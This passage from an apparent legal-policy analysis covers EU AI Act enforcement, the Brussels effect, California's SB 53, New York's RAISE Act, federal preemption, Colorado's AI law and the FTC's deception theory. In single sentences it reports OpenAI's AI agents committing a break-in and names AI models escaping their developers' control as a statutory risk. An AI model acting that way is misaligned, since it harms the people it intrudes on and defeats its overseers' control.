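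The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September 2026 that it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power avoids much of the difficulty regulators had with Clearview, because the Commission can close the European market without going through a foreign court. It can rely on authorities and companies in Europe, including the cloud firms, app stores and deployers that pass the model on. An order could do little about weights that Europeans have already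 downloaded.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, gave the AI Office more powers over finished systems. The Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another firm in the same group, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until an operator complies. It can also inspect premises, but its inspectors would need American consent to enter an office in San Francisco.

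The AI Office has few people for this work. In spring 2026, its web page (European Commission, *European AI Office*) listed more than 125 staff, many of whom promote AI rather than police it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in that unit at the end of July. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

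### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so the date probably comes from the letters. It is consistent with Virkkunen's statement for the Commission on 26 August, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) is dated 1 September but appears to describe the same requests.

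Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety advice. Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them.

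Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A year after the duty to publish began, then, many developers had not met one of the Act's simplest requirements. Euractiv had reported earlier that many of the published summaries had little detail.

If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can impose a fine only if the company still does not answer. In the autumn the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By late November it had published no fine or order against a model provider. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged it to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend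 on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing they used, and that the EU lacks the capacity to check these reports.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most of the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems were originally due to start in August 2026. These are systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit, education and policing, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Their providers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The amendments moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. They also gave providers of generative systems already on sale in August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output. A new ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent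 took effect the same day.

The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards companies would have used to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline had been August 2025. The amendments did not postpone the duties of model providers.

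### How EU rules can spread

The EU AI Act can spread beyond Europe in two ways. The de facto effect occurs when companies follow EU rules everywhere because they prefer that to maintaining two versions of a product. The de jure effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because a company already paying to comply with EU rules may want its home government to hold its competitors to the same rules.

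David Vogel, an American political scientist, described this pattern in *Trading Up* (1995) as the "California effect". California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, and once they could build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea in a 2012 article and the book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world without anyone else's agreement if five conditions hold.

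The EU market must be too valuable for developers to abandon. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them rich by world standards, and OpenAI reported some 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2025. This condition holds for the largest developers. It holds less strongly for a small company with few European customers, or for one that gives its model away and earns nothing from European downloads.

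**Regulatory capacity** means that the authority has the expertise and power to make companies obey. The AI Office has ample legal powers, but it has about one safety specialist for each company that received a copyright request, and the developers it supervises employ far more people who understand the models. The EU only partly meets this condition, and its capacity will remain hard to judge until the Commission completes a contested case.

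For companies to follow EU rules worldwide, those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest standard then meets the others too. This worked for car exhaust, which regulators measure on a single scale. AI rules cannot be ranked on a single scale. The EU requires more documentation than most places, but China requires chatbots to avoid political content that European law protects, so complying with the AI Act would not satisfy China's regulators.

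The targets of regulation must be inelastic, meaning that the people or things regulated cannot move away. Owners can move heavily taxed capital abroad, but European consumers stay in Europe. The Act applies according to where users are, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters or training to Texas. The developer can, however, withhold its product from European users, as AI firms have repeatedly done.

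**Non-divisibility** requires that making one version for the EU and another for everyone else be impractical or more expensive. This depends on which part of the product a rule affects, as the earlier comparison of filters and weights showed. Tests for biological or cyber risks meet the condition, but labels that tell people they are talking to a machine do not. A published training summary fits less neatly, because the developer writes it for the EU but an author in Kenya can read it too.

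The conditions favour spillover most clearly for the safety work that large developers do before release, and least for notices, filters and features.

### When one global version is cheaper

To make the last condition more exact, suppose the Californian developer has a new model that will earn money for 12 months before a better one replaces it. The model makes a profit of €80 million a month outside the EU and €20 million a month inside it. Complying with any one of the following three EU rules costs €30 million, including lost European sales.

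- The training rule requires the developer to leave certain material out of the training data. The model becomes slightly less useful, which would cost €1 million a month in profit outside the EU if everyone got this version. Training a second model for Europe would cost €120 million.
- The filter rule requires a filter on some answers. Using it worldwide would also cost €1 million a month outside the EU, but running it only in Europe costs €4 million in all.
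- The checking rule requires three months of outside checks on the finished model and no change to the product.

The table gives the total profit over the 12 months, in millions of euros.

| Choice | Training rule | Filter rule | Checking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, released everywhere together | **1,158** | 1,158 | 870 |
| Separate EU version from the start | 1,050 | **1,166** | Not possible |
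| EU release three months late | 990 | 1,106 | **1,110** |
| No EU release | 960 | 960 | 960 |

Without any rule, the model would earn €1,200 million. Under the training rule, it would earn €1,158 million (1,200 − 30 − 12) with one global version, or €1,050 million (1,200 − 30 − 120) with a separate EU model. One global version earns more whenever following the EU rule elsewhere costs less than keeping two versions. For the training rule, those costs are €12 million and €120 million, so the whole world gets the European model. For the filter rule, they are €12 million and €4 million, so only Europeans get the filter.

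The checking rule delays release by three months. The developer loses €300 million in profit if it holds the model back everywhere, compared with €60 million if it delays it only in the EU. Each month of delay matters more when new models replace old ones faster.

Withdrawing from Europe makes sense only when serving it costs more than it brings in. A smaller developer with the same costs but only €3 million a month in European profit would earn €36 million there over twelve months. Following the training rule worldwide would cost it €42 million, so it would do better to leave.

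A company may also consider breaking the rule. If the large developer's turnover is €5 billion, the maximum fine is €150 million. Ignoring the training rule would make financial sense unless the chance of that fine was above 28%, the point at which the expected fine reaches €42 million. The threat of losing the European market, worth up to €240 million in the example, is therefore a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

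### What forecasters expected in 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. They tentatively concluded that both the de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the law. They thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies selling high-risk systems.

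The forecast was written before ChatGPT came out, when the draft Act dealt mainly with high-risk systems. Lawmakers later added the main duties for general-purpose models. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, nobody can yet test the forecast's most confident predictions. The draft's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules have taken effect, as have the duties for general-purpose models.

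### Safety frameworks and voluntary compliance

Safety frameworks are the best candidate for a de facto effect. All the leading American developers now publish documents explaining how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do about them, and they apply these to a model wherever people use it. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the EU code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Nothing suggests that OpenAI tests the models it sells to Americans less carefully.

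But the frameworks are older than the code. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would write one. The code's drafters borrowed a good deal from these documents, so Californian companies also influenced the EU's code.

Authorities outside the EU now promote similar practices. California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House on a safety plan built on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The EU AI Act has probably made the frameworks more detailed and harder to abandon, because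 a company that drops one now risks a fine. The Act is much less likely to be the reason the frameworks exist.

### Late launches and licences that exclude Europeans

Companies have also kept products out of Europe while offering them unchanged elsewhere, which is the opposite of a de facto effect.

| Product | First release | EU release | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
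| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over privacy and training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No particular law named |

All four launched in Europe before the AI Act's duties for models began in August 2025, and the reasons given for the delays concern other laws. The cases are therefore better evidence about the GDPR and competition rules than about the AI Act, though critics of EU regulation often cite them against the Act. They show that companies normally respond to legal doubt in Europe by delaying for a few months, as expected from the checking rule in the example. They also show that delays tend to be temporary, and companies with a large European business rarely withdraw for good.

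Developers of open-weight models cannot delay a release by country in the same way, since anyone can pass the file on, so some have used the licence instead. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for its image-handling models excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on those models. Meta, which had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation, repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. The Chinese company Tencent went further by licensing several of its Hunyuan models only for use outside the EU, the UK and South Korea.

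A licence of this kind lets the developer argue that it never placed the model on the EU market, and it moves the legal risk to whoever uses the model there. A student in Lyon can still download the file, but a careful European company will avoid the model, so the licence mostly excludes users who follow the rules.

### Laws modelled on the Act

Among the AI laws of large economies, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, most closely resembles the EU AI Act. It sets rules for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health, hiring and credit, requires labels on AI-generated content and adds safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing. It applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and larger foreign companies must name a local agent. But fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly €18,000, and the government promised not to impose any for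 at least the first year. Unlike the EU act, it has no list of banned practices. Korean lawmakers had worked on AI bills for several years, so the resemblance cannot be due entirely to EU influence.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect the following March. It sorts systems by risk, and those in the highest class face the heaviest duties, including checks that they meet the required standard. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would ban some uses, regulate others as high-risk, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover in Brazil. It would go beyond the AI Act by requiring developers to pay for copyrighted works they train on. The bill was still before the lower house at the end of 2025.

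Japan took a different approach, passing an AI law in May 2025 that contains no penalties. Canada's bill, which had used a category much like high-risk, lapsed in January 2025. The idea of sorting AI by risk has clearly spread, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected, but enforcement has spread less, and a Korean fine of €18,000 will not make a developer change a model it deploys worldwide.

### Pressure from the United States

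Bradford's theory assumes that a company deals with the EU on its own, but most large developers are based in the United States, whose government has intervened on their side. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules five days earlier.

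The Commission had reasons for the delay besides American pressure, although the timing suggests a link to Washington. The standards were late, and in July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. American pressure also did not change the rules that matter most to American developers. The duties for general-purpose models stayed the same, and the AI Office got its powers on the planned date.

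A threat of tariffs may have more effect on how the Commission uses those powers. Officials in Brussels know that a large fine on OpenAI, or an order to withdraw one of its models, would be a trade dispute as well as a legal decision. The Commission has so far only asked questions, which carries little risk. Uuk reports that the Commission has also revived its push for a global agreement on AI since Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, though its president, Ursula von der Leyen, expects this to take time.

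## US states against the federal government

The Trump administration has treated state AI laws much as it treats European ones, as obstacles for American companies. Valid federal law overrides state law, though not EU law. But the president cannot override a state law by order alone. That takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency to which Congress gave the power, and Congress has not passed a general AI statute.

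State law matters outside the United States because much of the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has its headquarters in California. The state's attorney general can sue these companies in a local court and collect penalties from nearby assets, which none of the European regulators could do with Clearview.

### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute specifically on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

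The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

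- publish a safety framework and follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk and of the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months;
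- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The chatbot that gave two people the wrong dose of heart medicine would fall far below these thresholds, so those two people would have to rely on other laws.

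SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Its main effect is to make a large developer's own promises legally binding, since a developer that violates its published framework breaks the law. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

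Employees who assess or manage these risks are protected if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Without their reports, the state often could not know that a company had departed from its framework.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. The penalty is far below the AI Act's maximum and is a small sum for the largest developers unless the state can prove many separate violations. These developers probably have more to fear from a public lawsuit by their home state, such as the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

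### New York, Illinois and users elsewhere

New York's legislature passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Before the act was signed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that two aligned state laws might withstand federal preemption better than one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended version drops the original bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

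The New York and California laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the state's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's definition of a frontier developer does not explicitly require a connection to California.

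Your AI Reference (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety statute, and that the sponsors of a federal bill wanted to regulate the subject of all three states' laws at the federal level instead.

People in other countries probably benefit from these laws too, because a developer cannot test a model's weights for Californian users alone. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and the risks it covers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, do not depend on where a user lives. People abroad can also read the published reports and complain if a company departs from them.

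It is harder to show that the state laws caused these practices. The frameworks predate the state laws, as they do the EU code. SB 53's preamble acknowledges this, and its only criticism is that developers' reporting was uneven. The EU's duties also began five months before California's, so a company's 2026 safety report may partly reflect both sets of duties. The state laws have most likely changed what companies disclose more than how they test.

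Incident reports under California's SB 53 are confidential, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments, so the EU's AI Office has to get its own report from the developer, even about the same event.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states, as with the safety of nuclear reactors. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

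California's SB 53 looks safe from express, field and conflict preemption for now. No federal statute names it or regulates frontier models generally, and a company can publish a safety framework without breaking any federal law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a federal rule on incident reports is at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers follow that rule instead.

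Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed (like the federal minimum wage), or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. With a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and developers would in practice have to meet it. A ceiling would remove that deadline, so developers could take the full 15 days to report to any American authority. Much of the argument in Washington is about this choice, because the federal duties under discussion closely resemble California's.

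Congress is also limited in how it can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that a preempting law must regulate private parties, and that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. A federal statute that sets duties for AI developers easily meets this test. A bare ban on state AI laws is more open to challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gives companies a right to operate free of state rules, as airlines have had since deregulation.

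### State rules that reach across state lines

A company can challenge a state law even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids states to favour their own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

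*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the most useful precedent for AI. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce almost none, so nearly all the cost of new pens fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control farming in other states, such as Iowa.

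The Supreme Court unanimously rejected any general rule against state laws with effects outside the state. Many ordinary laws have such effects, and the Court read its older cases as being about states that favoured their own residents. The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges have no way to weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty. Others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on trade. But five of the nine, including one who voted against the producers, accepted that they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

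Similar reasoning would apply to a rule about training data. Suppose Arizona banned any chatbot whose training data included unreliable medical pages. The invented Californian company trains its model outside Arizona, just as the farmers raised their pigs outside California. The ban would not discriminate, because it would apply equally to an Arizonan developer, and after *Ross* its effect on training in California would not be enough to invalidate it.

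The company would have a better argument about the burden than the pork producers did. A pork producer can keep some pigs in larger pens and send only their meat to California, but a developer cannot cheaply make a separate model for Arizona. Arizona could argue that its rule protects hospital patients, which is a more conventional local benefit than the treatment of animals in Iowa. A court would probably uphold a modest rule of this kind, but might well strike down one that forced an expensive retraining for a small gain in safety.

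Arizona would have a weaker case if it banned the company from training such a model, whether or not anyone in Arizona could use it. The *Ross* opinion left open a challenge to a state law that directly regulates outside transactions with no connection to the state. California could face such a challenge if it applied SB 53's definition of a frontier developer to a Texas firm with no staff or users in California. The issue hardly matters for Google or OpenAI, which have both.

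### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado is the clearest example of a state retreating. In May 2024 it became the first state with a broad law on "high-risk" AI, a category the EU's drafters had also used. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they could not agree on changes and postponed the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

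In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court in Colorado to block the state's law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued, among other things, that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by pressing developers to change their models' output. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by banning some discrimination while permitting other kinds, because the law did not count the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as algorithmic discrimination.

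On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

The state repealed the 2024 law before any court decided whether it was constitutional. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, because there is nothing left to decide. xAI would need new arguments to challenge a law based on notice and review. The case therefore gives other states little guidance on how far they may go in regulating AI.

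The lawsuit probably hastened the repeal, since it came weeks before the law was due to take effect. But local businesses and the governor had wanted a rewrite for two years, and the legislature might have weakened the law without any pressure from Washington. A state with a more united government might have kept defending its law. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Minnesota was still defending its ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs when the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge.

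### The failed moratorium and the executive order

Congress tried to stop state AI laws before it had agreed on any of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after governors and attorneys general of both parties objected. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed that December.

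President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 discordant" state standards and names Colorado's law as one that might force models to give false results. An executive order directs federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law or release a company from obeying one, and this order must be carried out "consistent with applicable law". Its force therefore depends on powers that officials already had:

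| Instruction | Legal basis and limits |
|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws | The government could already sue, but a judge must agree that the state law is invalid |
| The commerce secretary lists "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal effect by itself |
| States on the list lose some remaining broadband money | The department may attach conditions only as far as Congress allowed |
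| The communications regulator considers a national disclosure standard that would preempt state law | Its powers cover communications, and Congress never clearly gave it power over AI models |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deception preempts state AI laws | The commission can interpret its statute, but courts decide what the statute preempts |

Officials must also draft a national law for Congress to consider. The draft must not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft, so the Justice Department's task force can still challenge state laws on these subjects in court.

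The order can still affect states that never lose a lawsuit. A small state with a large rural population may care more about broadband money than about an AI bill, and defending a statute against the federal government is expensive. The order offers developers little protection, since a company that ignored SB 53 because of it would have no defence if California sued.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

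The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain how the statute affects state AI laws. The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the proposal's main warning, that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed that law.

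According to this reasoning, consumers expect the most accurate answer available because developers market their chatbots as helpful. A developer that secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as equal results for different groups, therefore misleads those consumers. A state law that demanded such steering would require what federal law forbids, so federal law would override it under the doctrine of conflict preemption.

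This argument has a gap. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the risk arises when developers change their outputs without clearly disclosing it. A company could then obey the state law and disclose the change to its users. If that disclosure satisfies both governments, the company can comply with both laws, and the FTC would have to show that the state law obstructs a broader aim of the FTC Act of 1914.

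The FTC's proposal also faces First Amendment objections. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and the way social media companies select posts. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government cannot make itself the arbiter of truth. But if steering a chatbot's answers is protected speech, a state that orders developers to steer them also has a constitutional problem, as xAI argued about Colorado.

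A policy statement describes how an agency intends to use its existing powers, so even a final version would not bind anyone the way a statute does. A judge deciding whether the 1914 statute preempts a state law could find the FTC's view persuasive but would not have to follow it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal drug regulator that had announced, without a binding rule, that its labels preempted state lawsuits.

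The statement could still influence developers, because the FTC can open an investigation without first establishing preemption. It is most relevant to laws that regulate a model's outputs. It is less relevant to SB 53, which requires companies to publish and report information but not to change any model's answers.

### The FRONTIER Act

An act of Congress could override state AI laws, but its sponsors have already had to narrow their plans. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's central bargain is that the federal government would regulate frontier models, while for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate AI development. States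 could still regulate the use and deployment of AI.

The federal duties came largely from California law, so the California effect would have worked through Congress. A summary by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte lists the same $500 million revenue threshold, the same requirement to publish a framework, and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for incident reports. The reports would go to a federal centre for AI standards, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them.

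The draft would have overridden two other Californian rules, according to a paper by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). One requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The other includes a requirement that large AI companies watermark generated images, sound and video, which the draft would have replaced with voluntary standards. Here preemption would have limited state requirements to less than California already demanded.

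The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. The bill keeps the published frameworks and incident reports, adds independent audits for the largest developers, and creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive the reports. The sponsors also narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, thinks the bill still displaces state safeguards and complains that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the bill preempted the employee protections in SB 53, it would remove them without replacing them.

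How much state law survives such a bill depends on its savings clauses, which list the kinds of law it leaves in force. A distinction between developing a model and using it can be hard to apply. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, put duties on both developers and deployers. An ordinary lawsuit can also involve both development and use. If the injured user in Arizona persuaded a jury that the company should have trained its chatbot differently, the company might argue that the verdict regulates development.

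A federal law can block state claims even if it has a savings clause, a provision meant to preserve them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car safety law expressly preserved claims under state common law. The Supreme Court still barred a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. A federal AI law that let developers choose their own safety measures could similarly block state lawsuits over those choices, even if it had a savings clause.

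For now the bill has no legal force. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule usually begin with cost. Complying with each additional set of rules takes lawyers and paperwork, and the executive order says that start-ups suffer most. This is a fair objection to California's training-data law, which has no size threshold, but a weak one to SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A company of that size can afford to send New York a report it has already written for California. Costs would grow if 20 or 30 states passed frontier laws with different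 definitions and deadlines, but so far New York has moved closer to California's text.

A stronger argument is that state duties could conflict. One state could require developers to correct a hiring model for unequal results while another forbade that correction. The developer could use different settings in each state, but a national employer would then have trouble comparing applicants across states. No such pair of state laws has yet forced a developer to choose, and the sharpest conflict so far comes from the FTC's own proposal.

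State AI rules also face a democratic objection. About 39 million people live in California, and the other 300 million Americans have no vote there. If California's rules decide how companies train and test their models, its legislature governs Texans and Floridians who may disagree. It also governs people in Lyon, who have no vote in Washington either. Americans outside California can at least ask Congress to override the state. The objection is a good reason for Congress to write its own rules, but a much weaker reason to block state rules without replacing them.

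Defenders of state law often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Colorado's replacement law fits this argument, because other states can see how its notices and human reviews work before copying them. The argument applies less well to a rule about training. If a developer follows that rule in every copy of its model, the rule affects the whole country and no state is left for comparison. The case for state authority is therefore strongest for rules about use, and the June draft made roughly the same distinction between use and training.

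States have moved faster than the federal government. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier bill in September 2024, and a year later California had a law that both he and much of the industry could accept. Acting quickly can cause problems. Colorado passed a law that its own governor doubted and then spent two years trying to repair it. But without state laws, large American developers would have had no domestic legal duty in 2026 to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Their September agreement with the White House is only morally binding.

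Congress could set a ceiling on state regulation and still keep the states as a backstop. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, returning power to the states unless Congress acted again. Such a deadline gives developers one set of rules for a while, and it gives supporters of federal oversight some protection if Congress preempts state law and then neglects the subject.

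## Tribal nations and outside AI companies

Tribal nations, like states, make their own laws and must yield to Congress. But courts give them much less power over outside companies than states have, even on their own reservations. When California sues OpenAI, the state's authority to regulate a company in San Francisco is not in doubt, while a tribe that sues an AI company usually has to prove first that its law applies to the company and that its courts have jurisdiction.

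### How federal law treats tribes

The United States recognises more than 570 tribes. The Supreme Court called tribes "domestic dependent nations" in 1831. *It's None of Your Business* (Carter and Rotman, 2021) explains that under this status, tribes may govern themselves, manage their land, own businesses and regulate outsiders who operate on that land.

These powers are older than the United States, so a tribe needs no permission from Congress to pass a data-protection code. Congress can still limit them, and courts have held that tribes lost some of them simply by coming under American rule. In 1978, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that tribes cannot prosecute non-Indians, though Congress has since restored that power for domestic violence and some other crimes. A tribe's authority over an AI company is therefore almost entirely civil. It may be able to tax the company, require a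 licence or hear a claim for damages.

A community without federal recognition generally cannot use these powers against outsiders. The Chinook Indian Nation sued for recognition, but federal courts held that the decision belongs to the political branches. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026).

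### The Montana test

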